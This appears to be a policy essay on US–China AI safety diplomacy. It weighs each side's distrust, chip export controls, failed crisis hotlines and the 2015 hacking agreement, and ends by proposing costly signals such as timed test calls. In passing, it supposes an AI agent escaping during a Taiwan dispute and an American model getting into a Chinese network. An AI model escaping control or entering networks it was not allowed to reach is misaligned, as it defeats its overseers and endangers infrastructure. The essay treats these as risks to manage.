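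### Why Americans doubt China

One American complaint is that China breaks off talks to punish the United States for unrelated actions. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, eight months earlier. The AI talks also lapsed after Geneva, but it is harder to say who was to blame, because the United States changed presidents eight months after that meeting.

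Technology theft is an older grievance. In December 2018, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that more than 90% of the economic espionage cases his department had brought over seven years involved China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). That figure depends partly on where prosecutors looked, but it is too high for that to be the whole explanation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models, violating OpenAI's terms of use.

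Some of what Americans describe as cheating was legal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, accuses China of exploiting "dangerous export control loopholes", according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese companies had rented computing power in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which American rules mostly allowed. The Commerce Department had said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on global access to chips, and then did nothing for well over a year. Unlike smuggling chips, using a gap that the other government has left open is not bad faith by most standards.

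The complaint most relevant to the incident channel is that Chinese officials don't answer American calls in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The American ambassador tried for hours to reach someone in the Chinese government, and China held the crew for 11 days. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, and in 2015 their militaries added an annex on crisis communications to an earlier memorandum. But Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and its defence minister refused the American call about the balloon in February 2023.

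China's defence ministry explained that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for a call. American officials think this is backwards, because a crisis line is meant for times when the atmosphere is bad. But Chinese officials suspect that a reliable hotline would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China's coast. RAND has a similar worry about AI, that better safety methods might encourage a rival to take risks.

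China has answered some American calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Military contacts also resumed after the two presidents met at Woodside in November 2023. Beijing seems to answer when it wants information or when relations are improving. The dangerous case for AI would be an agent that escapes during a dispute over Taiwan, when Beijing might not answer.

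### Why Chinese officials doubt the United States

Chinese officials have heard American leaders say they mean to stay ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May 2026 Bessent said he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading. He said the plan was to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted China to accept American rules.

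Chip controls make this suspicion much stronger. The United States widened them in October 2023, 29 days before the Woodside summit, and again in December 2024, 16 days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. The Geneva talks on AI took place on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. Washington has imposed so many restrictions that some would fall near any meeting by chance, but that is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

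The latest American chip restrictions came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence, unless they are for data centres that American companies run there. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. AsiaOne reports that Trump had also threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings.

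The timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with Shenzhen. American newspapers and politicians had spent the previous week asking whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, had diverted some to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. The Commerce Department was under pressure for being too lenient, and it stressed that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule. So Bessent's department helped write new chip restrictions while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with China.

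Ten days earlier, Vice-Premier He Lifeng had told Bessent in a video call that China was seriously concerned about recent American restrictions. Both sides promised to manage their differences properly, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that after the new rule, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion that went against the two sides' "common understandings". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

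It is hard to say whether Washington broke a promise. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum, Paul Triolo described a pledge from the October 2025 Busan meeting that neither side would take steps the other viewed as major escalations. He thought the Beijing summit had failed to reaffirm it. Because the pledge depends on how the other side views an action, either government could easily break it by accident or invoke it against almost anything. Chinese officials can sincerely call the new rule a breach while American officials regard it as routine enforcement.

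Many in Beijing also suspect that safety talk is a way to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned of this. In his July speech on human control of AI, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing at first took Anthropic's Mythos model for American hype, or for a pretext to deny China access. Officials still feared American motives, but they later had a reason to talk because they began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them.

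The suspicion that the talks are a trick to slow China down is partly right. American officials say that the chip controls exist to preserve a lead, and some of the same people talk about safety. But the safety concerns could still be sincere. If the talks were only a trick, the White House would have had little need to ask six American companies to hire outside auditors.

Selling more chips might not settle the matter either. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but security officials didn't trust the seller. Lee reports that Beijing slowed earlier purchases because officials disagreed about whether buying the chips would make China more dependent on the United States.

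### The hacking agreement of 2015

In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi reached an agreement on commercial hacking. It is the best available test of whether China keeps a promise about technology when outsiders can't easily check compliance.

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists what the two governments agreed on cybersecurity. Neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would review those responses twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, and would have a hotline for disputes about them. The text also named the agencies that would attend the reviews, including the FBI and China's ministries of public security and state security.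 In September 2026 the two governments published nothing so specific about AI.

The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. Beijing had never accepted the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit, and it considered American complaints hypocritical after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed how much the United States spied. Brookings' *A new type of cyber relations* recounts that a joint working group on cybersecurity set up that year had not survived. China had suspended it in 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies.

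Obama kept the threat of sanctions open. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he said, standing beside Xi, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

Nine months later, there was some evidence that China was keeping its pledge. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups of hackers that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It had found 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. The number of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be complying, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage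 Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

The fall began in mid-2014, however, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it mainly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and the American charges and threats of sanctions. The count dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. But the count stayed low for at least eight months afterwards, which suggests that publicity was not the only reason.

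The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith had doubted the agreement from the start. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016), he acknowledged the fall in hacking but argued that some hackers had probably been working for themselves or for local patrons, and that American investigators told Xi who they were. On this view, Washington mostly helped Xi do something he already wanted to do, rather than coercing Beijing. This explanation fits the dates better than one based on the agreement alone. It would also be encouraging for AI, since a Chinese leader presumably wants to know if a Chinese company is hiding a dangerous accident.

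The numbers have weaknesses too. FireEye could count only what it could detect with its tools or learn from its customers, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Companies at the time often took months to discover an intrusion, so the last few months in the data were probably undercounted. The count also included spying of every kind, although the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, hackers collected data on navigation software, which an army or a manufacturer could use. Nobody outside the Chinese government could tell whether the army or a manufacturer had asked for it, and the pledge's wording, "knowingly support", also allowed Beijing to claim that it hadn't known about a theft.

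In spring 2018, the office of the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the agreement. In a November update, it found that China "shows no sign of ceasing" its theft from American companies' networks, the technology news site MeriTalk reported. The State Department was more cautious and was still "monitoring" China's adherence, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *State Department 'monitoring China's adherence' to 2015 agreement on espionage*.

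In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of a hacking group known as APT10, which they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said that this violated the 2015 commitment. Britain, which had its own agreement with China, made the same accusation (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). Beijing accused Washington of "fabricating facts" (Klein, *China accused by US and allies of 'massive hacking campaign'*).

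The Trade Representative's finding deserves some caution because it helped to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. Britain's accusation is harder to dismiss, since Britain wasn't fighting a trade war with China. No court has tested the APT10 charges, because neither defendant has stood trial. Still, China probably broke the agreement within about three years.

Even so, the agreement was probably worth having. It seems to have reinforced a fall in hacking that had already begun, and it gave Washington a written promise to point to when hacking resumed. It helped that Obama had sanctions ready and that private security companies could count intrusions without Beijing's permission. At present, no outsiders could check a promise to limit AI training in the same way. The agreement also seems to have lasted about as long as relations were tolerable, which is a bad sign for AI talks that trade negotiators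 conduct between tariff disputes.

### The conduct test applied to AI

The four tests give a more exact picture than asking whether either side is sincere. The hacking agreement is included for comparison.

| Test | Hacking agreement, 2015 | United States on AI | China on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends people with authority | Yes: cabinet-level officials, with police and intelligence agencies | Partly: Bessent speaks for the president, but his department doesn't test models | Partly: He Lifeng can bargain, but China's list for New York had no AI regulator |
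| Answers questions | The two sides agreed to review each other's responses twice a year | Little public evidence | Little public evidence; no public confirmation of what Bessent said about Shenzhen |
| Keeps small promises | Yes at first: the first review took place on 1 December 2015, before the deadline | No sign of the November session or a working incident channel | The same |
| Changes practice at home | Fewer known intrusions, then American findings of violation | New company commitments, which officials haven't linked to the talks | New safety guidance, which officials haven't linked to the talks |

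Neither government has a good record of keeping its promises, and the missed November session is the clearest failure. Both had promised to hold it, so outsiders can't tell which one was responsible. China may have delayed it out of anger at the chip rule, or the United States may have had nobody ready to send.

Some evidence from that same week is in China's favour. Xi met Trump as planned, three days after the new chip controls. In the reported statements, neither Chinese ministry threatened to suspend the AI Dialogue, although Beijing had suspended the nuclear talks in 2024 over a different grievance. Chinese officials may value the AI talks for their own sake, or they may not have wanted to spoil a summit in their own country.

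Chan, quoted in China Daily, thinks the official track matters because Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can discuss AI at all. If so, the Dialogue has already achieved something, since officials now have permission to talk. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful at the same event. Asked whether arms control was a suitable model, he said, "The short answer is no." He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and had too little data, and he preferred to start with standards and guidelines.

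Trusting either government also means guessing which of its officials will prevail. Trump said in November that one of his officials wanted to be friendly with China while another wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Lee describes a similar contest in Beijing between security officials and those who put development first. One group's promise may not last if the other takes over, so actions that a successor would find hard to reverse are worth more than friendly statements from current officials.

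### Costly signals each side could send

The United States could show good faith by publishing its framework for reviewing frontier models. Anyone, including Chinese officials, could then see whether American companies were getting around it, and a government with an empty framework would want to avoid that scrutiny. The United States could also be the first to report an embarrassing accident. If an American model got into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could tell Beijing within hours, before Chinese investigators had found it. The admission would expose an American company to lawsuits and the government to criticism, so a government that wanted to hide such accidents would stay silent and hope nobody found out.

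Washington could also bar the officials who write chip controls from using anything they learn through the incident channel. A promise to do this would do little to reassure Beijing, which couldn't check it. A law with penalties would bind the government more firmly. Loosening the chip controls would be the biggest concession Washington could offer as a sign of good faith, and Chinese scholars have asked for it, but Sheehan has good reasons for keeping that bargain out of the talks.

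China could show good faith by making its leading developers publish safety results. Only five of the ten largest had published any alongside a release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI count that Thorbecke cites. Such a rule would embarrass companies that do little testing, so Beijing would be unlikely to impose it if it wanted to protect them. China could also add a binding test for weapons-related abilities to its chatbot rules, which would delay some Chinese models. It could also prosecute someone for stealing an American company's AI secrets. Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers at Washington's request shortly before the 2015 summit.

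Given the history of the hotlines, China's simplest and most useful signal may be to answer calls on the incident channel promptly. The two governments could agree to unannounced test calls and publish how long each side took to answer. Suppose a government that takes the channel seriously answers 95% of test calls promptly, and a government that does not take it seriously answers 60%. For an observer who starts with a 50% estimate that the government is serious, ten prompt answers in a row would raise that estimate to about 99%.

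That calculation assumes that each call is an independent test, which isn't quite true. A government could answer every routine call and still ignore the one that mattered. Some tests would therefore have to take place when relations were bad, such as the week after an American arms sale to Taiwan or a new set of chip controls. A call answered in Beijing that week would be better evidence than all the calls answered in quiet months.
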